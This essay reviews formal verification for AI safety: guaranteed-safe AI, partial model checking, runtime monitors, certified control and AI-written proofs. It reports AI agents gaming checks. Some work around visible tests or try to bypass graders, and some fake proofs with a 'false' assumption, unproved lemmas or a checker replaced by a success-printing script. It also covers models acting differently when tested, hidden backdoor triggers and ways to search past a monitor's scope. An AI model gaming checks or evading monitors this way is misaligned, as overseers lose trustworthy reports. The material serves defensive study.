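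One example in the paper is a service that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the service to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. For each sequence it accepts, the verifier must show that the risk is below a chosen limit.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Engineers can apply the verifier to the AI system itself or to each output before it takes effect.

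Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numbers are comparable only within a column:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
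| 2 | Machine-learned causal models that people can test against known science | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
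| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
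| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A bounded search like Alloy's is hard to place on this scale. It would count as level 9 within its scope, but it doesn't quantify the risk outside that scope, so it falls short of level 8 as evidence about a system with no size limit.

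### Why its authors want more than tests

Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they can't establish an upper bound on how much remains. Users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

Dijkstra made the general point in 1970, but Dalrymple and colleagues add reasons that apply especially to AI. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same as in the test. Once other drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. Powerful AI systems are likely to change their own surroundings, so engineers should expect conditions to shift.

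An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find. More tests of the same kind help little with either problem, because the dangerous behaviour appears only after the tests or when someone uses the trigger.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system instead of only testing it, but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge builders also rely on generous safety margins.

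### Can a world model be good enough?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued against relying on such guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, thinks formal methods should be one part of a varied approach to AI safety. He pointed out that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The framework can avoid this problem by checking only the model's outputs.

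His second objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly which threats to worry about. One earlier proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that every sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

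Other critics make a similar point about physical machines in general. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software is free of certain bugs, but they can't prove that the lander will land safely. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

Supporters reply that a world model can be correct without being exact, as long as it allows everything that can really happen. It will probably also allow some things that can't. For example, a battery model that only limits the temperature to below 50°C is correct whether the true temperature is 20°C or 45°C, and it is enough to prove that a part rated for 60°C won't overheat. This approach is called conservative over-approximation, and it works like the abstractions in model checking.

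For DNA, supporters suggest checking whether any protein that the sequence codes for could help a virus enter a human cell, instead of simulating the whole body. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This cautious test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss toxins, which do harm without infecting anyone, so it could guarantee safety only from infection.

A guarantee can also cover only a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. Operators could approve a system for ten steps at a time and switch it to a safe mode if the next approval fails. But a hundred approvals in a row carry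 the same risk as a thousand steps, unless the operators use what they observe along the way to correct the world model.

Supporters also say that critics present a false choice between certainty and mere estimates. A sound limit of one failure in a million is weaker than a proof that failure is impossible, but it is still a guarantee.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI agree with critics that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They recommend it for areas such as power grids, where the science is well understood. Critics find this frustrating because supporters argue that powerful, general AI systems need guarantees, but their case that guarantees are feasible is about closed domains.

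This is a fair complaint. A guarantee that an AI system won't manipulate people would need a conservative model of human psychology, and nobody has shown how to build one that doesn't rule out almost everything. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will replace AI systems with verified software, because machine learning will remain better at the tasks that suit it best. Guarantees are still worth having where they are feasible, for example in software that controls critical infrastructure.

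### Which compromises keep the guarantee

Of Jackson and Wing's four kinds of partiality, partiality in language is the easiest for guaranteed safe AI to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues already restrict what a safety specification can express. It can't require an unlimited amount of anything, so a system can satisfy it completely and then has no reason to seek more. The drawback is that some important ideas, such as "harm", are hard to express in any formal language.

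Dalrymple and colleagues list narrow goals that they think engineers could reach soon, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted location. The framework also allows an incomplete world model, as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification.

Under that requirement, an engineer can leave out a detail by allowing every possibility for it, but not by assuming that it never happens. Jackson's railway model left out a train's position within its track segment. If he had let the train be anywhere in the segment and overrun the end whenever that was possible, the model would have allowed every real collision, along with some impossible ones. The Alloy model of Referer validation assumed that redirects never happen, so it missed a real attack.

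A narrow specification also has to require enough of the program. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an existing method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny. On one standard set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But about 95% of the accepted programs stated no requirement for their results, so the verifier proved only side issues, such as whether the program finishes. In the team's own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of that system's programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of problems, which suggests that many specifications were too weak.

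Partiality in composition is riskier, at least if the guarantee is meant to cover a whole system. Suppose one controller is verified to run a power grid safely if demand changes slowly, and another is verified to run a network of car chargers safely if the price of electricity changes slowly. Together they could make price and demand swing faster and faster. The framework divides the proof for the whole system into obligations for each component, but engineers still have to show that these obligations together establish the guarantee for the whole system.

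Partial analysis gives up the guarantee. If a check may miss violations and nobody can say how likely that is, passing it doesn't establish a limit on the risk. The small scope hypothesis can't provide that probability, because it is about errors in general and not about any particular system.

Jackson and Wing might answer that everyday software has no guarantee either, and that finding most of its errors has still made it much better. Whether this holds for AI systems depends on how people discover the remaining errors.

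### When something searches for what the check missed

Suppose a control program accepts a billion different inputs, and 1,000 of them each trigger a separate flaw. A check finds 990 of the flaws, and engineers fix them. Ordinary users send the program ten million random inputs a year. Someone with a copy of the program tries a million new inputs every second, looking for one that causes a failure.

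| Flaws left | Ordinary users | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About ten failures a year | Finds a flaw in about a second |
| 10 | About one failure every ten years | Finds a flaw in about a minute and a half |
| 0 | None | Finds nothing |

The check made ordinary use a hundred times safer, but it delayed the searcher by only about 90 seconds. Ordinary users are almost as safe with ten flaws as with none, but the searcher fails only if there are none.

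The searcher can find a flaw even faster by knowing what the check covered. Suppose the check covered the smallest 99% of inputs and the ten remaining flaws are all in the other 1%. Searching only that 1% takes about a second on average, the same as if nobody had run the check. An exhaustive check of a small scope has this kind of boundary, so anyone who knows the scope can search outside it.

The strongest reason to think that Jackson and Wing's compromise won't carry over to highly capable AI is that a system that benefits from passing a check may find the cases the check misses. The small scope hypothesis is about mistakes that people make by accident, and those have no tendency to fall outside the scope.

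It needn't intend to deceive anyone. If developers generate many candidates and keep those that pass, the selection alone favours errors that the check can't see. Let *α* be the proportion of candidates that are correct, and *ε* the probability that the check passes a wrong one. The proportion of passing candidates that are wrong is then

(1 − *α*)*ε* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*).

If a check misses 1% of wrong candidates, about 0.1% of the candidates that pass are wrong when nine in ten candidates are correct. When only one in a hundred is correct, about 50% of those that pass are wrong. So a pass is weaker evidence of correctness on hard problems, just as it is early in a design, and hard problems are where people most want help from AI.

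*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems by asking human experts to re-mark answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts found that 28% of the passed answers were wrong when an AI model needed one or two attempts to get a pass, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight.

Selecting from more candidates can even make results worse. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, generated up to 2,048 small programs for each task and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored programs by running them, the chosen program improved steadily with more candidates and eventually matched 83% of the target outputs. When a learned judge scored them on surface features, the judge's scores kept rising, but true performance peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%. With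 a richer set of programs, performance levelled off instead of falling. A model checker is never wrong within its scope, so a bounded check should hold up better than this much cruder judge, but it has the same weakness outside that scope.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, especially for large programs, and further search didn't reliably close the gap. Some agents deliberately worked around the tests, while others built features that didn't work together. More capable models had smaller gaps. These results show that agents can satisfy an incomplete check without doing the job, but not that the problem gets worse as models improve.

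Incomplete checks can also catch attempts to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on very long software tasks. In about 10% of 1,300 runs, agents submitted work meant to bypass the grading, and several layers of checks caught all 132 attempts. This is encouraging, but the count includes only the attempts that auditors identified, so others may have gone undetected.

Operators can also make it harder for an AI system to find a flawed plan that passes a partial check. Suppose the system must submit each plan to a check that catches 99% of flawed plans, and that the outcomes are independent. If it can try again after every rejection, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one flawed plan through in 100 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 500. If the operators stop the system and investigate after the first rejection, the chance is 1%. This protection disappears if the system can practise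 on a copy of the check. It is also hard to maintain when most rejections are honest mistakes, because the operators will want to let the system continue.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have suggested removing the system's choice among correct answers for some tasks, by requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then give only that answer or none. However, few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer.

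Searching can defeat a complete proof too, if the specification has a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for a complicated idea such as harm may work well in normal use but fail once a system optimises against it (Goodhart's law). A narrow specification is therefore safest when the system has few ways to cause harm outside it. A DNA synthesiser can do little except make DNA, but a general-purpose agent with internet access has many more options, and a proof that it never uses one of them may add very little safety.

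The program that checks the proofs can also have flaws. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) describes errors that AI systems helped find in Lean, a widely used theorem prover. An AI agent used one to derive a contradiction, from which Lean would accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers have fixed these errors. This weakness is easier to manage than an incomplete check, because people can confirm the result with a second, independent checker.

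### Runtime monitors with a fallback

Engineers don't have to prove that an AI system always behaves well if another component stops it in time. The Simplex architecture, developed for control systems, runs a complicated high-performance controller alongside a simple, carefully built one. The designer works out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. If the system reaches the edge of that region, the simple controller takes over.

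The Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Its main flight controller is complex, but a second one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understand.

With this arrangement, the proof has to cover the simple controller, the recovery region and the switch between the two controllers. The complicated controller can contain an unverified AI model. The arrangement also makes short time horizons more useful, because the verifier only has to show that the next step or two will leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can recover.

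Dalrymple and colleagues include runtime monitors and backup systems in their framework, and they want monitors to look for signs that the world model is wrong. Even a real guarantee doesn't make this unnecessary, as some critics claim it would, because every such guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment, which the monitor checks while the system is running.

A fallback needs a safe state to move to and enough time to get there. Switching off a self-driving car's controller at full speed is dangerous, so the car must be able to pull over first. It is less clear what the fallback would be for an AI system that has already sent a persuasive message or published a dangerous design.

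### Certified control

Simplex depends on accurate information about the system's surroundings. In a self-driving car, that information comes from software that interprets data from cameras and laser scanners, often with large neural networks. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian will also be missing from the information the fallback controller receives.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) proposed a way round this in *Certified Control*. Daniel Jackson had argued against routine full verification in 1996, but he now wanted a complete proof of one small part of a car. Testing alone looked impractical because a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a lower death rate than human drivers, and any change to the code would invalidate the result.

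The goal was a monitor that engineers could verify, that would prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions, and that wouldn't brake without good reason. An ordinary monitor can't easily do all three. In falling snow, a simple one will either brake for snowflakes or risk missing a motorcycle, while one sophisticated enough to tell them apart is probably too complicated to verify.

In certified control, the main controller has to justify each action by sending the monitor a certificate with the proposed action and the sensor readings that show it is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select which ones to include but can't alter or invent them. The controller does the hard work of finding the evidence, and the monitor only has to check it.

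For driving ahead in snow, the process is as follows:

1. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever each of its beams hits.
2. The controller removes the points that it takes to be snowflakes and sends the rest to the monitor, arranged in rows across the lane.
3. The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the rows cover the whole lane, and that the gaps between points are no larger than a set limit.
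4. If any of these checks fails, the monitor blocks the action.

Each point marks the end of a beam that met nothing on its way. If the gaps are at most 10 centimetres in each direction, an object wider and taller than this can't fit between the beams. Such an object within the stopping distance would block at least one beam and produce a point that was too close, so the monitor would reject the certificate.

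Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32-line monitor performs these checks correctly. They also proved the claim about gaps by hand and used the solver Z3 to confirm it for up to about 100 points. So the project combined a general proof with a bounded check, as Zave had done for Chord.

The controller's code for the same task came to 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of those were in two general-purpose libraries, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the libraries are counted. They should be, since an error in either one could affect the controller's input. A real car's controller would also be far larger, because this one used no machine learning.

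The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. With suitable filter settings, the monitor let the car continue when the way was clear. The team then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, represented by plastic cables. The monitor detected the gaps in the evidence and stopped the car.

A second monitor checked whether the lane markings reported by a controller were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives from openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several cases where openpilot misread the lane. It also rejected some correct readings when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow for a car on the road, and the team hadn't verified this monitor.

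These were small demonstrations, and the guarantee is incomplete. A tall, narrow pole can stand undetected between the beams, and the laser monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. The published code takes the limit on gaps from the certificate, so a faulty controller could supply a limit that allows any gap. A real system would have to set the limit independently. The laser experiment didn't include the cryptographic signatures, although separate timing tests suggested they would be fast enough.

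Even so, this compromise is more promising for AI than a check that may miss violations. The specification is narrow and the controller is unverified, but the monitor's analysis is sound. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, a controller searching for a way past the monitor could exploit what the specification leaves out, such as the narrow pole, but it couldn't find a case where the monitor misapplies the specification. Engineers know these omissions in advance and can decide whether to accept them.

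Roboticists are still developing the idea. *Planning to Stop* (2026) separates proposing from checking in the same way, for robots that must reach a goal and stop there. Its guarantee covers a limited stretch of motion, provided the evidence about the surroundings is valid and the controller carries out the certified plan. If something goes wrong, a brake stops the robot safely.

Certified control works best when people can state the danger in physical terms and a trusted sensor can supply the evidence. The claim that nothing is within stopping distance meets both conditions. Lane markings are harder, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledged, because they are a social convention. No sensor can sign a reading that shows an AI system's medical or political advice is harmless.

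## Does AI-written proof remove the reason for partial checking?

Jackson and Wing argued for partial checking in 1996 because proof was expensive, costing by their estimate about ten times as much as specification. AI systems can now write many such proofs for a few dollars each. If a proof costs no more than a bounded search, engineers may have no reason to settle for the search.

### Proofs that AI systems can write

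Machine-checked proof suits AI systems because a theorem prover rejects a faulty proof, however convincing it looks. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) describes Aria, a tool built around Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 (and unrelated to the British agency discussed below). Kan tried it on Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Without human help, the tool proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about parts of Rust's standard library, including its locks.

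People had already stated these lemmas in a workable order and published proofs of them, which the AI model may have seen in training. Kan's tool also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the unfinished Lean version of Iris. That is somewhat better evidence, though proofs of the same facts existed in Coq.

Results for other languages are also strong. In its review of earlier work, *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) mentions 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects verified with a tool called Verus. The best AI system, using models from 2025, solved over 80% of them. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports verified versions of more than thirty algorithms, which Claude Code wrote and people reviewed. One is the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, which determines whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its nodes.

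Whole programs are harder. *Vero* gives an agent 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for a multi-file Lean project. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it couldn't prove usually depended on a few shared invariants that it never found. Finding invariants also took most of the effort in the seL4 proof.

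The agents could choose their own algorithms. In five cases an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, and proved all 250 specifications. When the agents had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201. The specifications set no limit on running time, so the slower programs still met them.

AI-written proofs are still long. GPT-5.5's median was 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. That ratio of about 17 to 1 is not far below seL4's, which is about 23 to 1, but no person had to write GPT-5.5's proofs.

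### What a proof costs

The best figures on cost come from Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TLAPS-Bench*. They gave AI agents TLA+ specifications of real protocols and systems, each with properties to prove. An agent had to find the invariants itself and write a proof that the TLA+ proof system accepted. The test used 70 properties from 12 specifications, after the team had set aside those that agents found too easy. Each AI model made three attempts:

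| AI model, at its highest effort | Properties proved | Total cost | Cost per property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 | $4 |

These costs include the failed attempts. Sol's proofs averaged about 500 lines.

Sol proved all 15 properties of one cache-coherence protocol, including liveness properties. For the version of Raft in the etcd database, it proved that each term has at most one leader, but it did not prove that committed entries survive. No AI model completed the proof for Wildfire, another cache-coherence protocol.

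More effort didn't always help. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of partial proofs for two properties of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, and proved neither. Astra proved both after finding a simpler invariant, in which a recorded vote and an acknowledgement still in transit both count as claims of support for a leader. This let one argument cover many different steps.

Cheng and colleagues also used agents outside the test to prove properties of several write-ahead logs, the records that let a database recover from a crash. Engineers had model-checked these designs heavily but never proved them.

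An AI-written proof is trustworthy only if the AI can't change the claim or the checker. Some agents tried to pass the check without a valid proof. One added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which anything can be proved. Another cited a lemma without proving it, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message. The team blocked these tricks by making the specification read-only, tracing every lemma that a proof relied on, and rechecking each proof with a clean copy of the tools.

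### Design models that pass and are still wrong

A theorem prover rejects a bad proof, but a model checker will pass a bad design model if it satisfies the properties it contains. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write TLA+ from 100 English descriptions. Only 30 of the 300 results passed the model checker TLC. The others often failed because they didn't use names that TLC required but the descriptions hadn't given.

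Most of the 30 passes meant very little. Nine of the design models never left their initial state, and another nine were checked only for whether each variable had the right type of value. The remaining 12 left their initial state and were checked for a property of their behavior. Bisharat and colleagues also report that only five passes survived a stricter test, but the test's logic is doubtful because it replaces each invariant with "TRUE" and expects the check to fail. A design model that satisfies a real invariant should also satisfy "TRUE".

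*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, comparing each answer with a human-written specification in both directions to catch any that allowed forbidden behaviour or left out required behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 38% of attempts and GPT-5 in 11%. Some wrong answers had passed the ordinary check because TLC used the answer's own definition of each invariant, and an answer can define an invariant as "TRUE", which always holds.

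The AI models in both studies wrote their answers in one go, without running TLC, and newer AI models are now available. Agents that can run the tools and compare a design model with real code do much better. The system described in *Specula* produced and checked design models of 48 real systems, with a median cost of $57 and a median time of under four hours per system. Its developers had previously spent months building such models by hand.

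All 48 of its design models needed repair. When the system tried to reproduce apparent bugs in the real code, about half turned out to be mistakes in the design model or its invariants. Agents also overfitted. For example, one agent made a model of the database Kudu match a recorded run by letting a machine overwrite the end of its log regardless of what was there. Model checking showed that this change also allowed a delayed message to delete committed data.

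*Specula* also compares its system with an ordinary coding agent given the standard TLA+ tools. The ordinary agent's design models of five systems scored 82% on *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark of model quality, but led it to only three bugs. The full system scored 100% and found 62. A design model can therefore be mostly right and still omit the behaviour that contains the bugs. Even the full system does not formally guarantee that its models match the code.

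There is less evidence for Alloy. According to *LM2Alloy* (2026), earlier researchers showed that AI models can write correct Alloy formulas for abstract properties, such as a graph having no cycles, but didn't test the formulas against real software. The paper's own system uses GPT-4o to translate a library's documentation and source code into separate Alloy specifications, then generates tests for the library from each.

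### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to decide what fast progress in AI means for formal guarantees. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

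One strand of the programme was to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning side of this system. ARIA cancelled that strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive without the grant, and thought he would probably have funded none of the applicants.

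The programme then dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to tools for modelling and proof. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It would start with secure software and move on to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improved.

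The programme has narrowed what it verifies, but it still requires proof rather than a bounded search. Dalrymple's stated reason for using a proof checker was that an AI system "must prove correctness for all cases". The first funding call for cybersecurity closed on 1 July 2026, and a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software in eight-week sprints, with machine-checked proofs of "key security properties" under stated assumptions. In Jackson and Wing's terms, this combines a partial specification with a full analysis. A separate team will attack each finished system, as in the HACMS trials. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

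ARIA had not yet named the teams from the first call when it opened the rolling one, so the new plan has no results to judge. The change is also little evidence of whether gatekeepers would work. ARIA gave them less priority because it doubted countries would agree on them in time, and because AI was advancing faster than the programme.

### If proof is cheap, why stop at a bounded search?

The 1996 ratio, with proof ten times as expensive as everything before it, clearly no longer holds, at least for designs within reach of current AI systems. Sol's three attempts at all 70 properties cost about $27 per specification, roughly half the $57 cost of producing and checking a design model of a real system. This comparison is rough, because the systems were different, Sol proved fewer than half the properties, and the $57 includes reproducing bugs in the code.

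A proof doesn't require anyone to choose a scope. While Cheng and colleagues were preparing their tasks, an agent found an error in a MongoDB specification that model checking had missed. Each transaction was supposed to read from one consistent snapshot of the data, but the specification let a transaction use two routers with different read times. The engineers' model-checking setup had only one router. The error fits the small scope hypothesis, since it needs only two routers, but the hypothesis doesn't help when the chosen instance is even smaller.

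So for a finished design that matters, especially one that attackers will study, the effort of writing a proof is becoming a poor reason to stop at a bounded search. Bounded search is still useful, though, because the agents that write proofs rely on it. In one *TLAPS-Bench* example, an agent tries to prove that two machines never use a shared resource at once. It proposes an invariant, runs TLC on a small instance, gets a counterexample, strengthens the invariant and tries again. Zave used Alloy in much the same way on the Chord protocol.

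Early in a design, when most claims are false, a counterexample is also more useful than a failed proof attempt. Sol left 39 of the 70 properties unproved. Until AI systems can prove nearly everything that is true, a bounded search gives an engineer some evidence about the properties left unproved.

### Proving the wrong thing

If AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty may also shift to specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is now the gap between what people mean and what they have specified. For example, a program asked to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could return 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if every repeated number should go, 1, 3, 4. An AI system can prove a program correct for either meaning. Only the user knows which one they meant, so no tool can fully check the specification without them.

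The strongest evidence for Lahiri's view comes from *SWE-Proof*, by Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026). They prepared a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the bugs under different conditions, using three verification tools.

| What the AI model had besides the bug report | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
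|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84–86% |
| The location of the code to change | 88% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94–96% |

The AI model did no better when it wrote and verified its own specification, but giving it a correct one eliminated most of the failures. Ma and colleagues prepared the correct specifications from known fixes, so the specifications contained information that the bug reports lacked. Some of the improvement comes from that information, though a good specification is meant to supply it.

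The hidden tests also missed many faulty fixes. The share of unaided fixes that passed fell from 85% to 58% when AI auditors looked for inputs on which those fixes behaved differently from the known correct ones.

In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications that the AI model wrote passed an audit. The most common fault, in about 42% of cases, was that the specification covered too little of the required behaviour. For example, if a bug affects both the function that reads a date and the one that prints it, an accurate specification of only the first would allow the second to stay broken. The auditors were also AI models, so these percentages are estimates.

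This complicates the idea that partial specification will become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. Jackson and Wing wanted engineers to choose what to leave out, but the AI model's specifications were partial by accident, and an AI system can't warn anyone about a gap it hasn't detected.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that generated 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs and labelled them with machine-checked proofs or refutations. Even at this scale, a proof shows only that the program meets the specification, not that the specification describes what anyone wanted.

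### Examples that people can judge

People often find an example easier to judge than a formula. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the elements shared by two lists, the user might see the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the proposed output 2, 2. Rejecting that output rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, correct judgements of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

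Examples can also expose a weak specification. Expert reviewers had rated one specification for the same task as strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result. An empty result therefore always satisfied it, even when the lists had elements in common. An automated check found the gap by changing correct outputs to wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them. A designer using Alloy's simulation to generate small examples would probably have found it too, because an empty result that shouldn't be allowed would soon have appeared.

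AI systems can produce such examples themselves. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025), GPT-5 read English requirements and generated cases that an Alloy specification should accept or reject. The cases detected many wrong specifications written by people. The requirements concerned the structure of simple designs, so the method may not work as well for requirements about behaviour over time.

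ARIA has reached a similar view. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Simulation is therefore the part of the lightweight approach that gains most when proofs become easy to produce. Bounded checking of a stated property gains much less, because it doesn't show whether the property is the right one. Better AI models will probably write better specifications, and may notice more of the cases that people forget. But if a request has two reasonable meanings and nothing in the code or documents favours either, even a perfect reasoner would have to ask which one was intended.

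### When there is no specification to prove

For existing software, an AI system can sometimes work out the specification from what people have written. The agents in *Specula* took their invariants from code, comments, bug reports and earlier fixes. In standard Raft, an entry is committed only after a majority of machines have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be configured to count entries that are only in memory, because its developers wanted faster writes. An agent found this decision in the code's history and wrote a weaker invariant, which avoided the false alarms that the standard rule would have produced.

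Some requirements don't fit the usual form of specification. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger programming tasks, it failed on 22 under every verification tool. Most of these 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, and the others changed things like internal data structures, so a specification of inputs and outputs couldn't describe the changes. Lahiri doesn't think anyone yet knows what a specification should look like for a machine-learning pipeline, whose purpose is to learn something nobody could write down.

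In other cases people haven't decided what they want. A specification for a power grid has to set a limit on the risk of a blackout, and those who would pay for more reliability may disagree with those who would lose power. Neither a theorem prover nor a model checker can make such decisions. ARIA is funding research on how people can reach them fairly.

Nobody knows in advance what answer a scientific model should give, so for models of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests verifying that they are consistent instead of trying to prove them correct.
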